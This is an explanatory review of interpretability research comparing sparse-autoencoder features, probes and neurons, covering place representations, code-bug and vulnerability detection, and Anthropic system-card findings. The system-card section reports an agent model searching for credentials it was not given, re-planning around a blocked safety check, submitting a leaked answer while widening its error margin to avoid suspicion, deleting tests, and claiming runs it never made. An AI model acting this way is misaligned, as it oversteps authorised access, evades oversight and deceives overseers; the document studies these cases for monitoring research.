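Over all six attributes, the SAE scored 52.8%, barely better than doing nothing. Editing its features changed the model's answer for country fairly often but usually changed other facts too, and it hardly ever changed the answer for language. The researchers chose the features using a classifier that predicted the attribute from the features' activations. This selected features for being informative rather than for affecting the answer, which may partly explain the poor results.

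*SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for SAEs, instead learns which features to swap by their effect on the output. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports that an SAE on Gemma 2 2B scored 71.7% overall on this version, with 69.8% for cause and 73.6% for isolation. The model and the SAE also differ, so better selection may not explain the whole improvement.

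*Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small* (Chaudhary and Geiger, 2024) also selected features by their effect, but with less success. It tested whether four public sparse autoencoders (SAEs) could change a city's country without changing its continent, and the reverse. In an early layer, the best SAE changed the country in 95% of cases but preserved the continent in only 51%. Plain neurons did about as well, with 96% and 46%, while distributed alignment search (DAS) reached 94% and 93%. The DAS result shows that country and continent can be separated in the model's activity, although the SAE features did not separate them.

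DAS may work somewhat less well than this result suggests. GPT-2 Small reliably gave the correct country and continent for only 40 cities with single-token names, and the test used new pairs of these cities rather than new cities. *MIB* (2025), a later benchmark that includes the country, continent and language tests, also found that methods can generally locate and separate these attributes.

Even when an SAE can be used to change the country a model assigns to a city, the change involves many features rather than a single "country" feature. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* examined three SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, each with about 65,000 features, and selected between 2,828 and 12,900 features associated with cities' countries, depending on the type of SAE. These high counts are partly expected, because each country can have its own features.

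The latitude and longitude results matter most for the idea of a map. The best method inserted activity from a real sentence about another city, and in nearly half of the cases Llama then gave that city's latitude. Because the activity came from a real sentence, this is better evidence than pushing a feature to ten times its maximum. It suggests that Llama uses something in the altered part of its activity when a prompt asks for a latitude. But that part has at least 32 dimensions, and nobody has shown that it contains the single direction found by Gurnee and Tegmark's probe.

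Llama could also store latitude as just another fact about a city, like its language. A map would also help answer other questions, such as which time zone a city is in, so changing a city's position on the map should sometimes change those answers. The best method cannot test this because its training penalises such side effects. Ordinary DAS, which has no such penalty, changed the latitude in 63% of cases but preserved other attributes in only 53%. The side effects could mean that Llama derives other facts from latitude, or that DAS copied much of the other city's identity along with its latitude.

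Latitude and longitude were also hard to separate from each other, as were country and language. A probe returns separate directions for latitude and longitude because its training data has separate columns for them, whether or not the model treats them separately.

### Remembering places and predicting new ones

A map should also help with places a model has no facts about. If one street is a short walk from the beach, the next street probably is too. Chu, Wang and colleagues tested this in *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (2026), using location descriptions from Airbnb listings in Los Angeles and London. They trained three open models, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 4 12B, to describe a location from its coordinates, and kept some areas of each city out of the training data.

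Before this training, descriptions by gpt-oss and Qwen matched the real ones less well than descriptions picked at random from the training data. After training, models that received the coordinates as text best reproduced the descriptions of locations they had been trained on. In areas left out of training, models did better when they received the location as a continuous vector, designed so that nearby places have similar vectors.

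Text coordinates work well as labels for looking up a memorised description, but the coordinates of nearby places can consist of quite different tokens. The continuous vector supplies the missing geometry from outside the model, so the better results don't show that ordinary language models have a map of their own. Chu and colleagues also probed the trained models layer by layer, and they describe the patterns only as "consistent with" spatially organised representations.

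### Places, coordinates and facts under the five claims

The table applies the five claims from earlier to language models, leaving out the Manhattan network.

| Claim | Feature for one place | Direction for latitude or longitude | Fact about a city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Yes, on text about the place | Does not apply, as every place has a value | Yes, usually across many features |
| Decodable | Yes | Yes, but mostly at the level of countries | Yes, for country and continent |
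| Can influence output | Yes, as with the Golden Gate Bridge | Yes, but the effect may come from country features | Yes, in the city swaps |
| Used on a given input | Yes, as with California and Texas | Some evidence when the prompt asks for coordinates | Yes, on many of the prompts tested |
| Path traced | Partly, from Dallas to Austin | No | Mostly not |

The evidence about coordinates is strongest for the claim that they can be decoded from a model and weakest for the claim that the model uses them. This is partly because coordinates are unusually easy to measure. Researchers can look up the latitude of 39,585 places and train a probe on them, but testing whether a model uses latitude requires an edit that changes only latitude. There is also good evidence that place features and facts can be decoded.

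A fact about a city counts as "used" if inserting another city's activity changed the model's answer. Researchers have shown this for groups of features or dimensions rather than for single features. The evidence also varies by fact. For cities outside the probe's training data, Huang and colleagues could read the continent with 96% accuracy, the country with 78% and the language with 60%.

If a model correctly answers that Porto is north of Lisbon, a probe may well find a higher latitude in its activity on "Porto" than on "Lisbon". The model could have compared the two latitudes, but it could also have recalled a statement that Porto is in northern Portugal, and the probe would give the same readings either way.

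## Security vulnerabilities: detecting a flaw, knowing the topic and acting on it

A program with a security hole may differ from a secure one by a single missing check, and it may run normally until somebody attacks it. If a feature labelled "unsafe code" is active on such a program, the model may have detected the hole. But the feature may be active only because the program deals with passwords or memory, which come up often in texts about security. The same doubt arises when a model is running commands and a feature labelled "policy violation" becomes active. The model may be treating its own action as a violation, or it may only be working on a task that involves rules and permissions.

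### Three code features in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues studied three features connected with faulty or dangerous code. They tested one, the code error feature, on a short Python function with a misspelt variable name, "rihgt". The feature was active almost continuously from the misspelling onwards. It was also active on similar bugs in C and Scheme, so it is not specific to Python. It stayed inactive on misspellings in English prose, so it does not respond to typing errors in general. Division by zero and function calls with invalid input also activated it, so it is not limited to misspelt names. A list of the passages that activate the feature most strongly could not rule out these other interpretations. The researchers don't claim that the feature detects every kind of error, and they suspect that many other features represent particular kinds.

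Clamping the feature to a high value on correct code made Sonnet produce a false error message. Clamping it to a large negative value on faulty code made Sonnet predict the output the code would have given without the bug. When the prompt also ended with a symbol marking a new line of code, Sonnet rewrote the code without the bug, although this depended on the details of the prompt. The negative clamping is better evidence that Sonnet uses the feature, because the feature was naturally active on the faulty code. Setting the feature to zero would have been a cleaner test, since its natural activation can never be negative.

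The researchers found the unsafe-code feature with a classifier rather than with prompts. It is active on code with security holes, on abstract discussion of such holes and on images of people bypassing security measures. When the researchers clamped the feature to five times its maximum, Sonnet wrote a C program with a buffer overflow. The program left no room for the extra character that marks the end of a string, so it wrote past the end of the memory set aside for the string. It also failed to release memory it no longer needed. Sonnet made neither mistake without the clamping.

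The backdoor feature comes from the largest SAE and is active on discussions of backdoors, which are hidden ways into a computer system. It is also active on images of hidden cameras, hidden audio recorders and jewellery with a USB drive inside. When the researchers clamped the feature, Sonnet wrote a program containing a backdoor, with helpful comments and a variable called "socket_backdoor". Someone trying to hide a backdoor would be unlikely to label it so openly, and the program reads more like a teaching example. This suggests that the feature represents backdoors as a subject at least as much as the aim of concealing one.

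Both results come from clamping, so they do not show what the features do in ordinary coding.

Another feature in the same study, active on the names of functions that add numbers, passed a stricter test. It was active on the function name "bar" when the program defined "bar" to add, but not when the program defined it to multiply. The same held when "bar" only called another function that did the adding or multiplying. The name was identical in every case, so the feature must depend on what the function does. It was also among the ten features with the strongest attributions when Sonnet had to work out the result of code that used an addition function.

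### Matched pairs

A similar test could show whether a feature detects a flaw or responds to the topic of security. The invented cases below show how these two possibilities differ.

| Text | Feature for the subject of security | Feature for the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| A recipe program that copies text without checking its length | Inactive | Active |
| The same program with the check added | Inactive | Inactive |
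| A login program with no known flaw | Active | Inactive |
| A news article about a data breach | Active | Inactive |

The unsafe-code feature fits neither column exactly, because it responds to discussion and images as well as to vulnerable code. A broader label, such as "something insecure", might cover all of these. To find out whether the feature distinguishes flawed code from sound code on the same subject, researchers need pairs of vulnerable functions and their patched versions. The two versions share a purpose, variable names and most of their text, so a feature for the subject should be about equally active on both.

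Suppose a feature's activation is 4.0 on a vulnerable function and 3.9 on the patched one. Almost all of that activation has a cause other than the flaw, but someone who saw only the vulnerable function could mistake the feature for a flaw detector. If the activation on the patched version is 0.2, the flaw is a much better explanation. Over many pairs, researchers can count how often the vulnerable version has the higher activation, which should happen about half the time by chance.

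Patches usually add something, however, such as a length check or an error message, so a feature could distinguish the versions by the added text. A good test therefore also includes edits of similar size that leave the flaw in place. Some flaws also depend on code elsewhere in the program, so the function alone may not contain enough information for any feature to detect them.

### Bugs in Java functions

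Melo, Mamede and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful for Java Function Bug Detection?*, used 740 pairs of buggy and patched Java functions. The bugs are of all kinds, not specifically security vulnerabilities. The pairs come from Defects4J and GitBug-Java, which contain real bugs from open-source projects, and from a version of the HumanEval programming exercises with artificially inserted bugs.

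The researchers ran the functions through GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2B and recorded the activations of public SAEs. They then scored each feature j by how much its activation differed within pairs:

Δⱼ = average over pairs of |fⱼ(buggy) − fⱼ(patched)|

The features with the highest scores went into a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees. It had to label single functions as buggy or patched. Melo and colleagues measured its success with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are right) and recall (the share of bugs found):

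F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

They used 80% of each dataset for training and the rest for testing, which gives roughly the test sizes below.

| Dataset | Pairs | Functions in the test set | Best F1 | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitBug-Java | 90 | 36 | 0.89 | Gemma 2B |
| Defects4J | 488 | 195 | 0.76 | GPT-2 Small |
| HumanEval | 162 | 65 | 0.67 | Gemma 2B |

These scores were higher than those of three language models that the researchers fine-tuned for the task, GraphCodeBERT and two sizes of ModernBERT.

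The scores are less impressive than they look. Half of the functions are buggy, so labelling every function as buggy would give a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67, which equals the best result on HumanEval. The score of 0.89 rests on about 36 functions, and the researchers tried every layer of both models and several numbers of features. With so small a test set, the best of many attempts can easily overstate how well the method works. The result on Defects4J is more reliable.

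The scoring method also ignores the direction of the difference. If a feature's activation is 2 higher on the buggy version in half of the pairs and 2 higher on the patched version in the other half, its Δ is 2, although its activation alone does not indicate which version has the bug.

One of the study's examples shows why a feature's activation near a bug is weak evidence that the model has detected it. A function builds the web address of a database and adds a slash even when there is no database name to put after it. A GPT-2 feature is strongly active where the code joins the pieces of the address, and Melo and colleagues take this as a sign that the model can locate the bug. But the patched version also joins pieces of an address, so the feature may only be responding to that operation.

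Melo and colleagues cite the interpretable features that Heap and colleagues found in random networks, and accept that their own features may also reflect superficial patterns in the text. They suggest that distinguishing between kinds of flaw, such as buffer overflows and injection attacks, would be stronger evidence than distinguishing buggy code from safe code.

### When flaws are rare

A test set that is half buggy also hides a practical problem, because most real functions have no security hole. Suppose that 1% of functions are vulnerable, and that a detector finds 90% of those and raises a false alarm on 5% of the rest. Among 10,000 functions, 100 are vulnerable and the detector finds 90 of them. It also raises 495 false alarms on the 9,900 others. Only 90 of its 585 alarms, or about 15%, are right. In general:

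share of alarms that are right = r × d / (r × d + (1 − r) × a)

Here r is the share of functions that are vulnerable, d is the detection rate and a is the false alarm rate. The result is the same quantity as a feature's specificity. If half of the functions are vulnerable, 95% of the same detector's alarms are correct. For half of its alarms to be correct when only 1% of functions are vulnerable, its false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.9%.

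Shan, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, tested a detector on data with more realistic proportions of vulnerable and safe code. Their test set from BigVul, a collection of C and C++ functions, has one vulnerable function for every 17 safe ones, and their test set from PrimeVul has one for every 44. PreciseBugs, which covers 13 programming languages, has one vulnerable sample for every four safe ones, and its test samples all date from after January 2023. For BigVul and PrimeVul, the researchers removed training functions that closely resembled a test function, so that the detector could not succeed by remembering them.

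They scored the detector mainly by the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for random guessing. It uses the numbers of true and false positives (TP and FP) and true and false negatives (TN and FN):

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

The hypothetical detector has an MCC of 0.85 when half of the functions are vulnerable, 0.49 at PrimeVul's proportions and 0.36 when 1% are vulnerable. A detector with a fairly low MCC on data with few vulnerable functions can therefore look excellent on a balanced test.

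### SAGE and what its features represent

Shan and colleagues report that language models represent vulnerabilities, but only weakly compared with everything else they represent about the code. They subtract the average vector for safe functions from the average for vulnerable ones. In the deeper layers, the resulting vector is less than 5% as long as the average vector for all functions. The two groups are easiest to separate in the middle layers and harder to separate later, so a classifier that uses only the last layer misses much of the signal.

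SAGE reads the vector at the last token of the code in each layer and trains an SAE on it. The language model itself stays unchanged. Unlike the SAEs described so far, this one learns from labels:

loss = reconstruction error + λ × sparsity penalty + γ × classification error

The last term is large when a linear classifier that uses the features confuses vulnerable and safe code. Training therefore favours features that separate the two groups, even if they contribute little to the reconstruction.

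The table gives the MCC for SAGE and several alternatives. The methods use CodeLlama 7B on the first two datasets and Llama 3.1 8B on the third, except for Claude Opus 4.5, a commercial model that the researchers prompted directly.

| Method | BigVul | PrimeVul | PreciseBugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.21 | 0.12 | −0.01 |
| Linear probe | 0.39 | 0.15 | −0.02 |
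| SAE trained without labels | 0.63 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| SAGE | 0.79 | 0.24 | 0.12 |

The strongest earlier method on BigVul, which trains the language model by reinforcement learning, reached 0.67 with Mistral 7B. False alarms are a problem when flaws are rare. Claude Opus 4.5 found 85% of the vulnerable functions in PrimeVul, but fewer than 5% of its alarms were right.

SAGE did best on all three datasets, but its scores on PrimeVul and PreciseBugs are low. Shan and colleagues attribute the drop to the limits of the underlying models, which lack knowledge of attacks missing from their training data. BigVul may also contain patterns that help a classifier but are not flaws, such as a coding style common in vulnerable projects. Shan and colleagues say they have reduced the risk of such shortcuts but not removed it. They also conclude that SAGE learns universal defect features, because its scores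 were positive across the 13 languages. The evidence is thin, since the Kotlin and Swift test sets contain six samples each.

The SAE trained without labels is better evidence of what a language model represents than SAGE, because the labels partly determine what SAGE's features mean. The SAE without labels still beat the linear probe on every dataset, so ordinary features do make some information about vulnerabilities easier to read. But this information is spread across many features. SAGE needed about 220 to reach 95% of its best performance, and a single feature labelled "vulnerability" would probably miss many flaws.

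These results support the claim that vulnerabilities are partly decodable. They are not evidence that a model uses the information when it writes or reviews code. Shan and colleagues call their account of the signal "descriptive rather than causal". Because they score functions one at a time instead of comparing each with its patched version, some of SAGE's success may come from recognising the kinds of function that tend to have flaws.

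### Features active while a model broke rules

The commercial models in that comparison date from late 2025. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, describes this newer model and its safety tests. It reports that the model could find and exploit previously unknown security flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Because of these abilities, Anthropic gave the model only to selected partners for defensive work.

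Mythos Preview acts as an agent, carrying out a task by running commands and reading the results. In rare cases, early versions broke rules or went beyond what the user had authorised. Anthropic examined such episodes with an SAE trained on activations from about two-thirds of the way through the model.

The features it reports were found in more than one way. For monitoring during training, an automated process compared texts with and without concepts such as deception, unsafe behaviour and cheating on a task, and picked out the matching features. Anthropic then flagged any transcript in which one of these features reached a peak activation in the top 1% relative to a reference set. It also added other features that stood out in individual transcripts. Anthropic used attribution in only some cases to find features that influenced the output, so we cannot assume that every reported feature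 affected what the model did.

In one episode, the model had to submit a code change but lacked the credentials to sign it. It told the user, who replied that it had managed before. The model then searched for credentials it had not been given. During the search, features for security risks, data leaks and unsafe code were active, as were features for persisting after failure and trying another approach. Anthropic concluded that the model had some awareness that the search might be unsafe or cross a boundary, but found no clear evidence that it represented the search as wrong.

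In another case, an automated safety check blocked part of a script. Mythos Preview acknowledged that the block was right but then planned a different way to get the same result, and the check blocked that too. Features for policy violations, evasion and secrecy were active as it wrote the plan. Anthropic also used an activation verbalizer, a model trained to describe internal activity in words, and its descriptions suggested that Mythos Preview regarded the plan as legitimate. Anthropic interprets the features as tracking the act of getting around a check, not a judgement that doing so was wrong.

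In the third episode, the model was told not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task, but it accidentally wrote a search that was too broad and returned the answer. It submitted this answer without mentioning the leak and, to avoid suspicion, reported a wider margin of error than necessary. No worrying features were active when it wrote the search. Once the answer appeared, features for cheating and for having privileged information became strongly active, followed by features for avoiding suspicion.

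From these and similar cases, Anthropic concluded that features active when the model misbehaves often indicate "some degree of awareness" that the action is unsafe or against the rules. It also reported that the worst behaviour was much less frequent in the final version.

### The case for reading the features as awareness

Awareness in this sense can simply mean that the model represents its own action as unsafe or forbidden, which need not involve consciousness. The episode with the blocked script gives some support to this reading. Features for secrecy were active although the text did not mention concealment, so they cannot have been responding to particular words. The leaked answer is stronger evidence, because the task stayed the same but the features for cheating became active only after the model had seen something it was not supposed to see. A feature for the general subject of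 the task would probably have been active earlier.

Steering also shows that at least one such feature can affect what the model does. Anthropic resampled the episode with the missing credentials while adding or subtracting the direction of the feature for unsafe and risky code. Subtracting it made the model search for credentials less often and carry on with the task by ordinary means. Adding a moderate amount also reduced the searching, but the model often described the task as unsafe and refused to continue.

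In some other episodes, a moderate push made the misconduct more frequent and a stronger push led to refusals. Anthropic suggests that these features represent both the forbidden action and something negative about it. On this account, a moderate push mainly makes the idea of the action more prominent, while a stronger one brings out the negative side enough that the model refuses. The feature's direction was closest to those for emotions such as disgust and rage, which fits this account, but the cosine similarity was only 0.13.

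If this account is right, an observer cannot predict what the model will do next from the feature's label, because the same activation could precede a violation or a refusal.

### The case against

The most obvious objection is that the features may have been active because the tasks were about security. A model that handles credentials and permissions has to represent risks and rules to do the work properly. After flagging transcripts, Anthropic had to discard groups in which the model was only reading about a concept or writing fiction about it, which shows that the features respond to subjects as well as conduct.

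To answer the objection, we need to know how often the same features are active when the model behaves well on similar tasks. Suppose a "policy violation" feature is active in 80% of episodes with a violation and 60% of similar episodes without one. Seeing it active multiplies the odds of a violation by only 80/60, or about 1.3. If it were active in just 5% of the episodes without a violation, it would multiply the odds by 80/5, or 16. We can't rely on the calibration set for this rate, because most of its transcripts may not involve permissions or credentials.

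Anthropic made such a comparison for directions that represent emotions and personality traits. It compared the steps before a destructive action with the steps before a harmless pause for thought in otherwise similar transcripts. Directions for positive emotions were more active before destructive actions, and those for negative emotions and carefulness were less active. The same comparison for features such as "policy violation" would be much more informative than a list of those active during the violations.

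Searching through many features makes the problem worse. If researchers monitored 100 independent features and each flagged 1% of ordinary transcripts, about 63% of those transcripts would be flagged by at least one feature (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Real features overlap, so the figure would be lower, but a reader who looks through hundreds of active features after a violation will probably find some whose labels seem to fit it.

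The labels can also be too strong. In one training task, the model needed to delete some files, but a bug in the setup left it without a tool to do so. It emptied the files instead, which was a valid solution. A feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active while it considered emptying them. Anthropic takes the activation to mean that the model represented its solution as morally wrong, and worries that rewarding the solution might teach the model to ignore restrictions. It is at least as plausible that the feature also responds to milder things, such as an awkward compromise, since the weaker activations of other features often fit their labels badly.

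In another episode, the model deleted a test file despite an instruction not to change the tests. The activation verbalizer's output repeatedly mentioned a grader, but no SAE feature for being graded was active. Anthropic suspects that the SAE was too small to have learned one. This is reasonable, but it means that the absence of an active feature is hardly ever evidence against a claim of awareness, even though an active feature can support one.

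### What the later system cards add

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, makes a stronger claim in its summary: when the model takes reckless actions for a user, "it is aware that these actions are transgressive while it engages in them". The evidence comes from transcripts that Anthropic flagged with probes and then examined mainly with a natural language autoencoder, whose descriptions of internal activity can contain invented details. The *System Card* is considerably more cautious in its detailed analysis, where it warns that such a description shows only that the model associates its situation with a concept, not that it is reasoning about the concept or acting on it.

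Some of the new cases answer the objection about the subject of the task. In one, a user asked about an image that had gone missing from the conversation, and the model described it in detail as if it could see it. The descriptions of the model's internal activity repeatedly referred to the answer as a fabrication. A question about a picture gives no reason to expect this, so the model probably represented that it had no image.

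Other cases weaken confidence in the labels. A probe for boredom flagged a transcript in which the model exploited a reference solution it had found. In a conversation about whether the model would agree to retraining, the internal descriptions mentioned resistance and sabotage, though its reply was calm and ruled out sabotage. Anthropic advises against treating these descriptions as the model's own stance, because the conversation was about autonomy and may have prompted those associations. The same caution should apply to descriptions of rule-breaking in a conversation about rules.

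Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) again uses a natural language autoencoder. One of the ten patterns it lists is "awareness of wrongdoing", in which the model did something it represented as wrong or against the rules but described it as routine. Another pattern resembles the missing image. In a chat where it could not run code, the model wrote that one version of a game program had won decisively "in my runs", but the descriptions of its activity indicated that it had never run the program. Anthropic judged that none of the patterns was a sign of significant misalignment.

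Two other patterns in the September card could look like deliberate violations from the outside but may not be knowing wrongdoing. Sometimes the model took an unauthorised action while representing its environment as fake and the situation as a test, so it may not have expected any real harm. It also sometimes took a consequential step that nobody had asked for while representing the user as having approved it, so it may have treated the step as permitted.

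The later cards make it more plausible that these models can represent their own conduct as false or forbidden, because similar cases appear in newer models and in areas other than security. They give less support to the claim that particular SAE features show this, because they mostly rely on other tools. In both cards, the investigators concentrated on transcripts that other monitoring had already flagged, and looked for differences between the internal descriptions and the visible text. This is a sensible way to find problems, but it cannot be used to estimate how often the same descriptions occur when nothing is wrong.

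### From awareness to intent

A model that represents an action as forbidden isn't necessarily acting because of the prohibition, or even in spite of it. A driver speeding to a hospital knows the speed limit, but the aim is to get there. Anthropic similarly speculates that, in the search for credentials, the model's drive to finish the task outweighed its assessment of the risk. Templeton and colleagues gave a related warning in 2024, distinguishing knowing about lies from being able to lie and from actually lying. They also pointed out that a model might use a feature for dangerous AI to explain that its developers had trained it to be harmless.

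Showing that a model intended to deceive requires evidence about its purpose. In the episode with the leaked answer, the model wrote in its reasoning that its margin of error should be "tight but not implausibly tight", and it chose a wider margin than it needed. The features for avoiding suspicion are consistent with an intention to deceive, but the written reasoning and the choice of margin are the main evidence. Without them, the same features could have been active because the model was considering how its result would look, even if it meant to disclose the leak.

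An experiment like the matched pairs of code could separate some of these possibilities. Researchers could give a model the same task twice, with the same credentials available, but permit it to use them in only one version. If the model ran the same commands both times and a "policy violation" feature was active only without permission, the feature would be tracking the rule rather than the subject of security. The researchers could then set the feature to zero in the version without permission. If the model broke the rule more often, the feature had been helping to prevent violations. If it broke the rule less often, the feature had been contributing to them, though perhaps only by making the model consider the forbidden option.

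## Whether probes or neurons answer the question better than learned features

In the tests on vulnerable code, an SAE trained without labels beat a linear probe on all three datasets, but in broader comparisons, probes have beaten SAEs. Some researchers have also returned to studying the model's own neurons, which much of the field had set aside in favour of learned features. If features are the wrong thing to study, researchers may need to reinterpret the evidence about people, places and code.

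### Probes and SAEs on 113 tasks

For *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks. These include deciding whether a named athlete plays basketball (yes for Jimmy Butler, no for Steve Balboni), whether a place in New York City is in Manhattan, and whether a headline ran on the front page. Others concern the mood of a tweet.

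The researchers ran each text through Gemma 2 9B and recorded the model's activity at the last token as a vector. They trained ordinary probes directly on these vectors. For the SAE probes, they passed each vector through a public SAE, kept the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differed most between "yes" and "no" examples, and trained a logistic regression on those features. They expected the SAE probes to help most when training data were scarce or flawed, because the features should already correspond to concepts.

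To keep the comparison fair, the study compared a practitioner who has five ordinary methods with one who also has SAE probes. For each task, each practitioner picks the method that does best on validation data and uses it on the test data. With plenty of balanced data, the second practitioner picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score was slightly lower than without SAE probes. An extra option can lower the score because a method sometimes does best on the validation data by luck.

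On average, SAE probes brought no meaningful improvement when the researchers cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one answer as rare as 5%, or flipped up to half of the training labels. SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression on altered texts, such as translations or texts with the names of cartoon characters in place of historical figures. The core results were similar in Llama 3.1 8B.

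One task was to tell whether a sentence contains the phrase "living room". The eight features that differed most included one labelled as mentions of living rooms, but also one labelled as objects and materials from scientific experiments. Keeping only the feature with the most relevant label raised the AUROC on altered texts by 0.024. The labels therefore helped somewhat to remove accidental correlations, but not enough to change the overall result.

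Peng and colleagues offer a simple explanation for why SAEs do worse than probes. An SAE computes its features from the model's vector, so the features cannot contain information that the vector lacks, and the SAE's imperfect reconstruction of the vector shows that some information is lost. A probe on the original vector can use all the information in it.

This makes probes the better choice for detecting a concept, but detection shows only that the concept can be decoded, not that the model uses it. The comparison still counts against SAEs, because if an SAE had recovered the units in which a model represents basketball players, a few of its features should have been hard to outperform, at least with little data.

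### Concepts nobody thought to look for

Peng and colleagues also argue that the negative results all come from tasks in which somebody names the concept beforehand. They include the steering tests in *AxBench* among these. A probe needs labelled examples, so a researcher has to know what to look for. An SAE produces a long list of candidate features without labels, and the researcher can search it for those that suit a purpose.

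Their examples include asking which concepts predict clicks on news headlines, and what a model represents after writing the first line of a poem. They call a concept unknown if the researcher could not have named it in advance as the right answer. Someone studying headlines knows what surprise is, for example, but may not know that it predicts clicks. They don't claim that SAEs are useless for known concepts, and they point to newer work in which SAEs do better, especially when cost matters.

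For the Kobe Bryant prompt, a researcher could have guessed that Los Angeles and California were involved in Sonnet's answer and trained a probe for each. But features for trivia questions also had large effects on the answer with some baseline tokens, and hardly anyone would have thought to train a probe for those.

However, finding a concept with an SAE only gives a researcher a hypothesis. The researcher can then collect examples of the concept and train a probe to detect it more reliably, but still has to intervene on the model to find out whether the concept affected its answer.

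### What activates a neuron and what the neuron adds

Researchers turned away from neurons mainly because the text that activates a neuron often has no common theme. Those texts show only when a neuron is active, not how it affects the residual stream.

Most recent open models use gated MLPs, in which each neuron computes two dot products with the incoming vector x:

g = gate · x and u = up · x

Its activation and its contribution to the residual stream are:

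a = σ(g) u

contribution = a w

Here gate, up and w are vectors of learned weights, and σ is a smooth function that is close to zero when g is strongly negative. The activation a changes with the text, but w is fixed. Since a can be negative, a neuron can add w in some contexts and subtract it in others. Researchers often treat these as two "poles" and describe them separately.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), by Shone and Dunlap of Anthropic's fellowship programme, gives an example from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Neuron 2760 in layer 28 adds the token "John" both in a prompt about the password cracker John the Ripper and in one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Anyone who compared the two prompts would probably call the neuron polysemantic, although it makes the same contribution in both. An automatic description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention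 John.

The sign of the activation also matters, because this neuron promotes "John" when its activation is negative. With invented numbers, if w has a dot product of −0.8 with the output direction for "John" and the activation is −3, the neuron adds (−3) × (−0.8) = 2.4 to the logit of "John", ignoring any later layers. Someone who looked only at w would conclude that the neuron suppresses the name.

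SAE features also have an input side, the encoder vector, and an output side, the decoder direction. Liu and Deng compared the two by checking which tokens each side matches. In Llama 3.1 8B, many features in early layers match a coherent group of input tokens, but the share that do becomes negligible after the first third of the model. Almost no features in the earliest layers promote a coherent group of output tokens, while more than half do in the last layer. The exact shares depend on cutoffs that Liu and Deng chose by inspecting features, but the pattern across layers remained when they varied the cutoffs.

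An early feature may therefore have an accurate label for what activates it but no simple label for what it makes the model write. This problem affects learned features as much as neurons, so the "John" example is an argument against labels based only on activating text, but it does not by itself show that neurons are the better unit.

### The J-lens

Comparing w directly with the output tokens works best near the end of a model, where few layers remain to transform w. For earlier layers, Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced this lens to find the concepts a model is ready to put into words.

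Elie, in *J-space, open models*, explains the basic measurement as a nudge. Change the residual stream slightly at one layer, and record how the vector at the final layer moves. Doing this for every direction gives a matrix of responses, called a Jacobian, and averaging over many positions and prompts gives the layer's typical influence, J. For a vector v added at that layer, the lens then estimates the change in every token's logit:

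change in logits ≈ U J v

U is the matrix that turns the final vector into logits. If the tokens with the largest logit increases are "Texas", "Texan" and "Austin", a researcher can conclude that v usually makes the model more likely to produce words related to Texas.

The J-lens can predict what a neuron tends to do, but showing what it did on a given prompt still requires an ablation. Suppose a nudge raises the logit of "Austin" by 2 in a tenth of contexts and has no effect in the rest. The average effect is 0.2, which is wrong for both groups.

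Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that the average can also be noisy, because gradients from some token positions corrupt it. Their improved version groups similar activations, fits a separate Jacobian to each group and learns how to weight them, which mostly means discarding the groups that give poor readouts. It was better at revealing the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

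Viswanath, commenting on the original study, quotes Anthropic's estimate that the lens accounts for less than a tenth of the activity in Claude. In a follow-up on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, Viswanath found that concepts in the rest of the activity can also have causal effects. A neuron whose output is unreadable through the lens may therefore still do something important.

### The case for neurons

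Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argues in the informal essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that the field misread the evidence against neurons. Much of that evidence came from InceptionV1, an older image model in which one neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the model with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same. By his estimate, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were then easy to interpret, so a shortage of neurons cannot fully explain why the original ones were not.

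Cammarata's preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3 32B suggest that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He thinks most apparent mixtures develop as a neuron extends its role during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself". Because "do it yourself" doesn't contain "iy", the combination looks arbitrary to someone who sees only the trained model.

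His percentages depend on how weak an activation is included and on what counts as one job. For instance, a neuron for Donald Trump is weakly active on MAGA hats and on people connected with Trump, and a neuron for the *Titanic* is weakly active on other voyages and on steam engines. Some of the *Titanic* neuron's activations seemed unrelated because the analysis covered only the preceding text, but they came just before the word "boat". The percentages are best read as a rough guide, which is how Cammarata presents them.

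In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which has many small MLPs, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. When the researchers set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. The strongest activations, which matter most to the model, are also the easiest to describe with a label.

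This result bears on the earlier dispute about the bridge feature's weak activations. Templeton and colleagues argued that these matter little, and that seems largely true for neurons in this model. But the result concerns the combined effect of all the weak activations on average loss, so a weak activation could still decide a particular answer.

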